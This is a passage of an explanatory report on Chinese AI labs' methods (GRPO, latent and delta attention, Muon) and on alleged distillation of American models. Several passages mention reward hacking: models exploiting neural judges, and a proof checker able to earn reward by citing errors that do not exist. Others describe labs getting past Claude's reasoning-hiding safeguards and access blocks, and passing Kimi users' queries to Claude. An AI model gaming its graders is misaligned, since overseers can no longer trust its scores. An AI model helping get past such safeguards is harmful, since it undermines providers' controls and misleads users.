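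Taken alone, latent attention is a more efficient version of a known method, and DeepSeek describes V3's basic architecture as still within the transformer framework. Latent attention is clever, however, because earlier methods saved memory by limiting the information available to the attention heads, and DeepSeek found a way to avoid most of that loss.

The same goes for DeepSeek's work on the mixture of experts, an idea from 1991 that Google researchers later adapted for large language models. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small expert networks, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one expert that every token uses. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Developers usually correct this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's routing score.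 After each training step, the program lowers the adjustment by 0.001 for an overloaded expert and raises it by the same amount for an underused one. The adjustment affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

### Reasoning from rewards alone

In reinforcement learning, the training program needs to know whether an attempt was better than expected. The standard method in earlier work on language models, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well each attempt will do. That second model is often as big as the first and takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets rid of it. The model answers each question several times, and the program compares every answer with the group:

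advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The average is 0.25, which puts the right answer 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) or about 0.43, gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely, within limits that keep any single update small. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A right answer gets a larger advantage the rarer it is, reaching 3.87 when only one answer in 16 is right.

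DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, using groups of 16 answers to each question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the team started from the pre-trained version of V3 and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The team did not use another neural network as the judge because models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. Each step used 32 questions, or 512 answers, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

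On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying contest for the US mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. It reached 86.7 per cent when the team took the most common of many answers to each problem. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

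DeepSeek had not shown R1-Zero how to do any of this during reinforcement learning. But the model had been pre-trained on a huge amount of human writing, which surely included examples of people checking and correcting their work, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened behaviour it had already learned. R1-Zero was also a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning and was weak at general writing. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and further rounds of training. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the scores.

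Before R1 came out, researchers in the field already knew that long reasoning worked and that reinforcement learning was the way to produce it. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had attributed o1's long reasoning to reinforcement learning, and *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* gives o1's score on the same 2024 contest as 74 per cent. But OpenAI did not publish its method. DeepSeek showed that a very simple method was enough, and published it.

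DeepSeek had also been working in this direction before o1. It published GRPO seven months earlier, in February 2024, as part of its work on a small mathematics model. GRPO raised the model's score on a set of contest problems modestly, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent, and did not visibly change the kind of reasoning the model produced. DeepSeek might have reached R1-Zero without o1, but nobody can tell how much later, or whether it would have committed the computing power without knowing that the approach could work. R1-Zero is best described as an important discovery within a paradigm that OpenAI had opened.

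### Moonshot's optimiser and new layers

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, which was the default for nearly a decade and which DeepSeek used to train V3, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. The recent corrections to such a matrix are usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others. Muon evens them out, so that strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 all become about 1, and the model also learns from the weak corrections.

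Muon had worked on small models. *MuonAll* (2025) lists two changes Moonshot made to use it on large ones: adding weight decay, which stops weights from growing without limit, and adjusting the step size for each group of parameters. Moonshot tested this version on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model. At a trillion parameters, training became unstable because some attention scores grew too large, so Moonshot added QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce queries and keys when the scores pass a limit. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated record of a summit in Beijing, Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin reports that Muon doubled the learning from each token and that QK-Clip kept the training of Kimi K2 stable.

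Other tests of the doubling have produced conflicting results. *Muon* (2025), a paper on combining the optimiser with latent attention, found that Muon needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's computation to reach the same result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed only 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW. For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the second saving is much smaller. Differences in batch size and in how carefully testers tuned AdamW may explain some of the gap.

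*Musec* (2026) casts some doubt on QK-Clip as well. In its tests at high learning rates, Muon with clipping oscillated or failed to converge. But the paper promotes a competing method, and its models were tiny, whereas Moonshot finished training K2.

Others invented the Muon optimizer, but Moonshot scaled it up and made it something developers could trust with an expensive training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4 among the models trained with it. The guide also cites Moonshot's paper as its source for Muon, so Moonshot is already getting some of the credit for inventing it.

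Kimi Linear, from October 2025, addresses the growing cache more radically than latent attention does. Each head keeps a table of fixed size and updates it with every new token. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer gives the table's size in K3 as 128 × 128, or 16,384 numbers. An ordinary head of the size used in V3 would store that many numbers after 64 tokens, and its cache would keep growing.

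Early versions of this idea simply added each new entry to the table, so entries blurred together. Moonshot's delta attention corrects the table instead. If S is the table, and k and v are the new token's key and value, then

S(new) = (I − β k kᵀ) D S(old) + β k vᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which by itself would leave the table unchanged. D fades the old contents, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new token overwrites them. If a contract sets delivery for May and a later clause changes it to June, both could be stored under the same key of length one. Ignoring the fading, a lookup would then return (1 − β) × May + β × June. At β = 1 it would return only June, whereas plain addition would return the sum of both.

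This correction rule is older than Moonshot. *Kimi Linear* (2025) presents delta attention as an extension of an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet fades everything in an attention head at one rate, while Moonshot's version lets each channel fade at its own rate.

Delta attention's fixed table cannot hold every detail of a long document, so Moonshot uses one layer of full attention, with DeepSeek's latent compression, for every three layers of delta attention. Only a quarter of the layers then need a growing cache. This explains the cache saving of up to 75 per cent reported in Frankenstein Transformer's *KDA Attention*, which also reports output up to six times faster at a million tokens. Moonshot claims that this mixture, tested in a model with 48 billion parameters, is the first of its kind to beat full attention in a fair comparison. It has since built K3, which has 2.8 trillion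 parameters, on the same method, an expensive commitment that suggests it trusts the result.

K3's other new component, attention residuals, changes how information moves up through the layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total with equal weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that as this total grows, any one layer's share of it shrinks. With attention residuals, the model scores the earlier outputs for each token and uses the scores to weight them. If three earlier layers score 2, 0 and 0, the standard formula for turning scores into shares gives them 79, 11 and 11 per cent, whereas a plain sum would count them equally. To save memory, Moonshot groups layers into blocks and scores the blocks.

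Raschka judges in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of K3's changes are more efficient versions of known parts, and that attention residuals are the exception. DeepSeek changed the same part of V4 differently, by widening the path between layers. Both changes rework residual connections, which Kaiming He and three colleagues introduced in 2015 at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains scaling efficiency as how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute. If the figure is right, Moonshot can do with 10,000 chips what would have taken 25,000 with K2's methods. The figure covers all the changes together, including a sparser mixture of experts and better training data, so it doesn't show how much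 the two inventions contributed. K2 was also a year old by then, and American laboratories, which publish no comparable figures, may have improved as much or more over the same year. Moonshot concedes in its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

### Adoption outside China

GRPO is the strongest candidate for the middle grade. Wolfe writes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that most early reinforcement learning on language models used PPO, while recent research on reasoning relies on GRPO. The American start-up Prime Intellect used a modified version to train *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model, on computers scattered around the world. Its engineers probably thought GRPO was worth using, since they put effort into fixing it. They changed the limits on each update to prevent sudden jumps, but still had trouble keeping the larger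 models stable.

Other developers have also adopted DeepSeek's architecture. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters that was built under a South Korean government programme for "sovereign" AI but draws on the work of two Chinese labs. The model has the same number of layers as DeepSeek's V3, the same width and the same arrangement of experts, with the router choosing eight of 256. Its developers chose 64 attention heads, half as many as V3, and cite Moonshot's experiments as a reason. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has no connection with Kimi K2, follows DeepSeek's arrangement of experts in its two largest models and copies the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in three smaller ones.

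Moonshot's newer methods are beginning to spread. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that shares its name with the Russian company Yandex's assistant and uses attention residuals in blocks of eight layers. Its developers added a learned scaling factor because it helped in their experiments. They also found that a naive version of the full method would triple the memory needed for saved intermediate results, and avoided this by recomputing some of them. *Complex KDA* (2026) extends delta attention, and the work used European and Swiss research funding and supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain.

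These adopters are mostly academics and developers some way behind the frontier. It would be more telling to know whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use Chinese methods, but they disclose very little about how they build their models. GPT-6.2 Astra might contain something like latent attention, which OpenAI might have copied or found first. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often American labs have borrowed Chinese methods or invented them earlier.

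Some indirect evidence suggests that public records undercount the borrowing. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared research papers with American patents. Researchers at American companies refer to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers, with only a modest preference for American ones. Patents often mention LLaMA, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly ever a Chinese model. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political caution keep the names of Chinese models out of patents. However, they counted references to models rather than methods, and a company can use Qwen without learning anything from how Alibaba designed it.

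### Has any Chinese lab opened a paradigm?

Three advances usually come first in lists of paradigms in language models, and each changed what other laboratories worked on. Google published the transformer in 2017. In 2020, OpenAI published scaling laws showing that a model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power grow, which let developers estimate the gains from ever larger models before building them. OpenAI released o1 in 2024.

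No Chinese method has yet pursued a target that nobody had thought of. Latent attention and delta attention reduce the memory or computation that attention needs, and GRPO simplifies PPO. Moonshot scaled up somebody else's optimiser, and the repeated layers in Z.ai's GLM-5.4 go back to a 2018 proposal. In every case the developers knew before they began what would count as a better result, because they could measure memory, computation or prediction errors. Finding a way to reach a known target is real research, but it is easier than finding a new target.

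Prominent Chinese researchers are often as critical as the foreign sceptics. At the Beijing summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that leading a new paradigm may be the core problem China still has to solve, and Z.ai founder Tang Jie warned that the gap with the United States might still be widening because American developers keep their best work closed. These researchers have commercial and political reasons to sound modest, but they know better than most what their labs have tried.

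The opposing argument is that the transformer was also promoted partly for its efficiency. One of its main selling points in 2017 was that it trained much faster than the leading designs, because it could process all the words of a training text in parallel instead of one after another. People called it a paradigm later, after seeing what that speed allowed. Delta attention is not obviously a different kind of advance, and it is only a year old.

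Large savings can also make new products possible. V3 would need about 4 terabytes of cache for a million-token text if it stored every key and value, but only about 70 gigabytes with latent attention. Agents that work for days have to keep very long records in context, so a cut of that size can determine whether they are feasible. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compression and other ways to save computation after the American export controls of 2022. Scarcity may have pushed researchers towards these problems, but that would not make their solutions less original.

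The record is also short. If Chinese laboratories had been equal to American ones since 2023, with an even chance of introducing each new paradigm, they would still have had a 50% chance of missing reasoning models. If agents count as another paradigm, as in the three eras that Cloutier and colleagues distinguish, the chance of missing both would have been 25%. The record is therefore two to four times as likely if Chinese laboratories cannot introduce paradigms as it is if they are equal to American ones. This supports the sceptics, but only modestly. Many strong laboratories outside China have not introduced a paradigm either.

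The evidence that Chinese labs are more than fast followers is stronger for methods than for paradigms. They produced GRPO before o1 and found a way to compress attention that others later studied and copied, which labs that only reproduced other people's work would not have done. Tang's plans for 2026 included models that remember and keep learning after their training ends, abilities he said humans have and current models lack. No one has yet established a standard way to do that, so it would be a fairer test of originality than another improvement to attention.

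## What do Chinese models learn from, and how much comes from American models?

Better methods let a model learn more from its data, but developers still need to get the data. Some people think China has an advantage in data because the state collects so much information, and because Chinese companies can read foreign websites while much of the Chinese internet is closed to foreigners. Sceptics argue that Chinese developers get their best training material by querying American models. The first claim is mostly about pre-training, and the second is mostly about post-training.

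### The supposed advantage in raw data

Pre-training takes trillions of words, and most of them come from the open web. Qian cites an estimate that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. That understates how much Chinese people write, because much of it is in apps such as WeChat and Rednote that outside crawlers (programs that collect web pages) cannot reach. But these apps block rival Chinese companies as well as American ones, and their owners have little reason to exchange data. Tencent, which owns WeChat, may be able to learn something from it, but DeepSeek and Moonshot cannot. Qian concludes that Chinese and American laboratories pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

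Censorship only partly limits Chinese developers' access to this shared pool. Tobin notes in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that American systems learned partly from sites that people in China cannot normally open, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. A laboratory can get around these blocks more easily than an ordinary reader, since anyone abroad can download all of Wikipedia as a file and pass it on.

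State surveillance produces huge amounts of data, but street footage is better for teaching a model to recognise people and cars than to reason. ByteDance should benefit more than almost anyone from private Chinese data, but its co-founder says its pre-training datasets are far smaller than those of the top American laboratories, so any national data advantage has not reached its language models.

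Training on raw data also takes a smaller share of computing power than it used to. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67 per cent to 7. The two companies may still be doing more pre-training than before, if their total computing power has grown more than about tenfold. But most of the growth has gone into post-training, which needs tasks and feedback that a large store of ordinary text does not provide.

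### Practice workplaces for agents

To train agents, developers build reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated workplaces, each with a starting situation, tools, a task and a program that scores the result. One environment might imitate the returns desk of an online shop, with invented customers and orders. The model's task is to refund a customer for a broken lamp but not for the postage. It reads the order, opens the payment page and issues the refund. A program then checks the shop's database to see whether the right customer received the right sum and nothing else changed. The model scores 1 if so and 0 if not, and the software resets for the next attempt.

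This works well for refunds because the developer knows in advance what the database should look like. It works badly for deciding whether the shop should stop selling lamps, because the consequences take months to appear and depend on many other things. The developer could simulate the lamp market, but the model would then learn to do well in the simulation, even where its designer got the market wrong. Environments also become less useful as the model improves. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from tasks it always solves, so the developer needs a steady supply of harder ones.

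American laboratories buy many of their training environments. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited several leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026, had heard that OpenAI and Anthropic pay over $10 million for some individual environments and spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports asking his hosts whether they bought from the same suppliers or had a similar industry at home. They told him that the Chinese data industry's quality was relatively poor and that it was often better to build environments themselves. Researchers spend a lot of their own time on this, and bigger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can have in-house teams to label data. This may be one reason some Chinese models are narrow, since a few dozen researchers are unlikely to think of as many kinds of work as an industry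 of suppliers.

AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* also reports off-the-record talk in Beijing in early 2026 of a second-hand market for training data. An American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled data, which the vendor could not resell for one or two months. Chinese laboratories could then allegedly buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. This is hearsay, but it would help explain why the Chinese lag is so often a matter of months. It can't be the whole explanation, because one or two months is much shorter than the usual lag. AI Proem also points out that Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes making agent training data on a large scale, which a company that simply bought its data would not need to do.

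### How distillation works

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train another, the student. The simplest method is to copy answers. A developer sends the teacher many thousands of questions, discards the answers that look wrong, and trains the student to predict the rest word by word, as it learned to predict ordinary text. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* gives an example from Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is that one expensive query can be used many times.

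An answer alone teaches a student model little about how to reach it, so developers also copy the teacher's reasoning. American companies try to hide their models' full reasoning, partly to prevent this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. A student model can learn from a plausible solution written afterwards, even if Claude didn't reach the answer that way.

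The teacher model can also judge the student's answers. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This extends reinforcement learning to work that a program can't check, such as a legal memo. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

Feedback on the student model's own attempts can be much more effective than copying. When Alibaba distilled its own Qwen3 models, this approach reached 74.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 55.0 per cent for copying, and took a tenth of the computing power of reinforcement learning. A student that only copies learns to continue solutions that have begun well, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

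Anthropic adds that laboratories use its models to generate the tens of thousands of different tasks that reinforcement learning requires. An American model can therefore supply the tasks, the worked solutions and the marking, all of which Chinese laboratories have trouble buying at home.

### The allegations

Chinese developers used to rely openly on American models. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* describes how the start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models in November 2023 with a system that used some technology from Meta's open LLaMA. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said that most AI companies did the same and that 01.AI had trained the model from scratch on its own data. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, programmers there turned to open models, at first mostly Meta's and later Chinese ones. The current dispute is about closed models,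 whose owners restrict the use of the models' outputs to build competitors.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, published its first figures that month and added more in June and September. The June figure comes from a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, and the September figures come from a misuse report covered by The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and by Inc. Russia.

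| Anthropic's statement | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

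Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The September report also contains an accusation that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that nearly 300,000 such requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained on the answers, and accuses DeepSeek of doing much the same.

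Two days earlier, on 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI had issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it.

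The advisory gives little evidence for the word "core" beyond the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and some of its details are careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI gives away.

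### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations in July, after American officials had threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), said that they lacked any evidence and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. The ministry's reply to the September advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accuses Washington of protecting a monopoly. The comparison with American companies is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids the distillation of Claude that it accuses them of.

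Chinese officials conceded slightly more in private. NDTV reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, they told the American side they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. The companies have said very little in public. None of the six answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory, and Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report.

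Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome and has long supported export controls. China's regulators may know more than they have said. According to Lawfare, companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the Chinese public, and must submit a self-assessment of over 100 pages that covers where the training data came from.

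Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the American safety group Redwood Research, independently ran a statistical analysis of Kimi K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. A model trained on Claude's outputs would be expected to do this, but K3 could also have picked up some of the habit in pre-training, because the web is full of conversations with Claude. Either way, the finding doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

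### How much the copied data could explain

Outputs from American models are probably a very small part, by volume, of what Kimi models learn from. Anthropic attributes about 26 million exchanges to Moonshot in all. If each gave 5,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be about 130 billion tokens. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens, over 100 times as much.

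Volume is a poor measure of influence, though, because a few thousand good worked solutions can change a model's behaviour more than billions of words of web text. The exchange counts also cover only the traffic that Anthropic detected, and leave out whatever the companies took from OpenAI and Google. But some of the counted traffic may have been ordinary work. Lambert found Chinese developers obsessed with Claude as a programming tool, and the agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software.

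An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The February figures fit the second view better, though they are too incomplete to rule out the first. If copying from Claude were the main source of ability, the heaviest users should have the best models. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek, yet Lambert found that Chinese laboratories regarded DeepSeek as their technical leader.

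### Does distillation cap a student at its teacher's level?

A student model trained to copy its teacher scores highest when it writes exactly what the teacher would have written, mistakes included, so training doesn't reward it for finding a better answer. It also learns from questions that somebody else chose, so it gets no practice at deciding which questions are worth asking. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for the stronger laboratories' next breakthrough.

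The model's skill can easily exceed this ceiling. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in 30 per cent of attempts. If the developer has it try a problem eight times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent. If a program picks out the correct solutions and the student trains only on those, the student can become more reliable than its teacher without reinforcement learning. A student with several teachers can also train on the best answers from each, and the advisory lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among Moonshot's sources.

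Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve the student model even further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have given them. Reinforcement learning alone raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME about fivefold, past the score reported for o1. The agencies allege that DeepSeek had already used outputs from American models to train V3, the model R1-Zero started from. Even if that is true, most of the improvement on the AIME came afterwards, without a teacher model.

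A student model has more difficulty surpassing its teacher when the teacher also grades its work. People can often recognise a good essay that they could not have written, and the same is probably true of models, so a student may surpass its judge to some extent. But the judge cannot reward strengths it does not detect, and a student trained for long enough will exploit flaws in the grading. These limits matter most for research ideas and other work that programs cannot check.

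K3 has become the main test case for how much Chinese models owe to distillation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited a small and very talented team with strong research in reinforcement learning, architecture and data. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the results but comes nowhere near fully explaining them, and he attributes many of K3's gains to its size.

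The dates support the view that distillation was only part of how Moonshot built K3. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had little more than five weeks to collect the data and train on it. That is long enough to improve a model's post-training, but almost certainly too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Claude's answers also could not have shown Moonshot how to build delta attention or attention residuals, because a model's outputs do not reveal its architecture.

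However, K3 did not overtake its alleged teacher, Fable 5, overall. Moonshot's own results put K3 ahead on about a third of the benchmarks. That is enough to refute the idea that a distilled model can't surpass its teacher at any skill, but it leaves open whether a laboratory that distils this much can ever lead.

Whether distillation displaces original research depends more on the laboratory's habits than on the student model. AI Proem quotes a view from inside one Chinese laboratory that months of its own experiments could improve its model less than waiting for DeepSeek's next open release. The same reasoning applies to waiting for the next Claude. A company short of chips may be right to wait, but if every company waited, nobody would explore new methods. So far, not every company has simply waited. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic accuses of distilling on a large scale, are also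 behind most of the original Chinese methods of recent years, so the same company can evidently both distil and invent.

### After American laboratories tightened access

Laboratories briefly became more open about their models' reasoning but have since become more secretive again. When R1 showed users its full chain of reasoning in January 2025, other developers felt pressure to show their models' reasoning too, according to thezvi. Anthropic now gives only a summary of Claude's reasoning by default. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic has also improved its detection of copying and may ask accounts from restricted countries to verify their identity. Since version 5.1 of Fable, new accounts that connect to the model through software have not been able to alter the text that comes before its reasoning.

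The American agencies recommend going further. Their suggestions, listed in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), include limiting the depth of reasoning shown to suspected distillers, varying the style of answers and quietly sending suspects to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

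Before the latest measures, Chinese companies had mostly responded to tighter access by finding other routes. They bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread their requests over thousands of accounts, so blocking one account achieved little. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek got past the mechanism that hides Claude's raw reasoning, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. DeepSeek's traffic in July averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, and some of the traffic was customers' questions.

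The measures that followed should eventually show how much Chinese developers depend on American outputs. If distillation is the core of their strategy, their lag should grow once copying becomes harder. The lag shrank in the summer of 2026 and returned to about its usual length by late that year, but the new defences may not be the reason. The United States also tightened its chip rules that autumn, and models released in October and November could still draw on data collected before the defences were in place. A better test would be whether models trained mostly in 2027 fall behind on open-ended work, where a model in training needs a good judge of its answers, while keeping up on mathematics and code, where a program can check them.

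## Can Chinese models do original research?

The people who set contest problems know the answers, and they choose problems that a good student can solve in a few hours. Researchers have no such assurance. In 1931, when he was 18, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős wondered how small the largest number in a set of whole numbers can be if every selection from the set must have a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 do slightly better because the largest is only 7. Erdős guessed that doubling is nearly the best one can do, meaning that however many numbers you take, the largest of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For 95 years nobody knew whether he was right, or whether a year's work on the problem would lead anywhere.

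Erdős also had to think of the question, which contest entrants don't have to do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what to prove is often much harder than proving it. Most of the evidence on AI research concerns work that falls between an exam and what Erdős did, in which a model looks for an unknown answer to a question somebody else has chosen.

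### A proof writer and a proof checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards prepares models poorly for original research, because it needs known answers and many research problems require a proof rather than a numerical answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek got around this by training a model to check proofs and then using it to train a proof writer.

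The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample. Complete proofs scored 1, sound proofs with small gaps scored 0.5, and fatally flawed proofs scored 0. The team then trained the checker to predict these marks, giving it a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its mark and the expert's.

The checker could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low mark but citing errors that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a reviewer to judge whether the errors the checker reported were real, and multiplied the checker's reward by the reviewer's score. The average quality of the checker's criticisms, as scored by the reviewer, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

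The proof writer has to mark its own work as well, and its reward has two parts:

reward = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own mark × quality of its self-criticism).

Suppose the writer produces a worthless proof. If it gives the proof full marks, it earns 0, because its mark is completely wrong. If it gives the proof 0 and correctly explains the errors, it earns 0.24. If it fixes the errors and correctly gives the new proof full marks, it earns 1. The writer therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it stops.

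As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the checker needs new training examples. DeepSeek ran the checker many times on each new proof and used the reviewer to confirm any errors the checker reported. This procedure completely replaced human markers in the last two rounds of training. Unlike exam training, the method can therefore continue on problems whose answers nobody knows. It still depends on what the checker learned from experts marking contest proofs, and it would miss any kind of error that neither the checker nor the reviewer can detect.

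For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 keeps a pool of 64 candidate proofs, checks each one 64 times and rewrites the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90. The Putnam problems had been public for almost a year, so the model could have seen solutions in training. This is less of a concern for the IMO result. OpenAI and Google had solved five of the six IMO problems in July 2025, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and DeepSeek matched them four months later.

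### Seed-Prover and the Lean language

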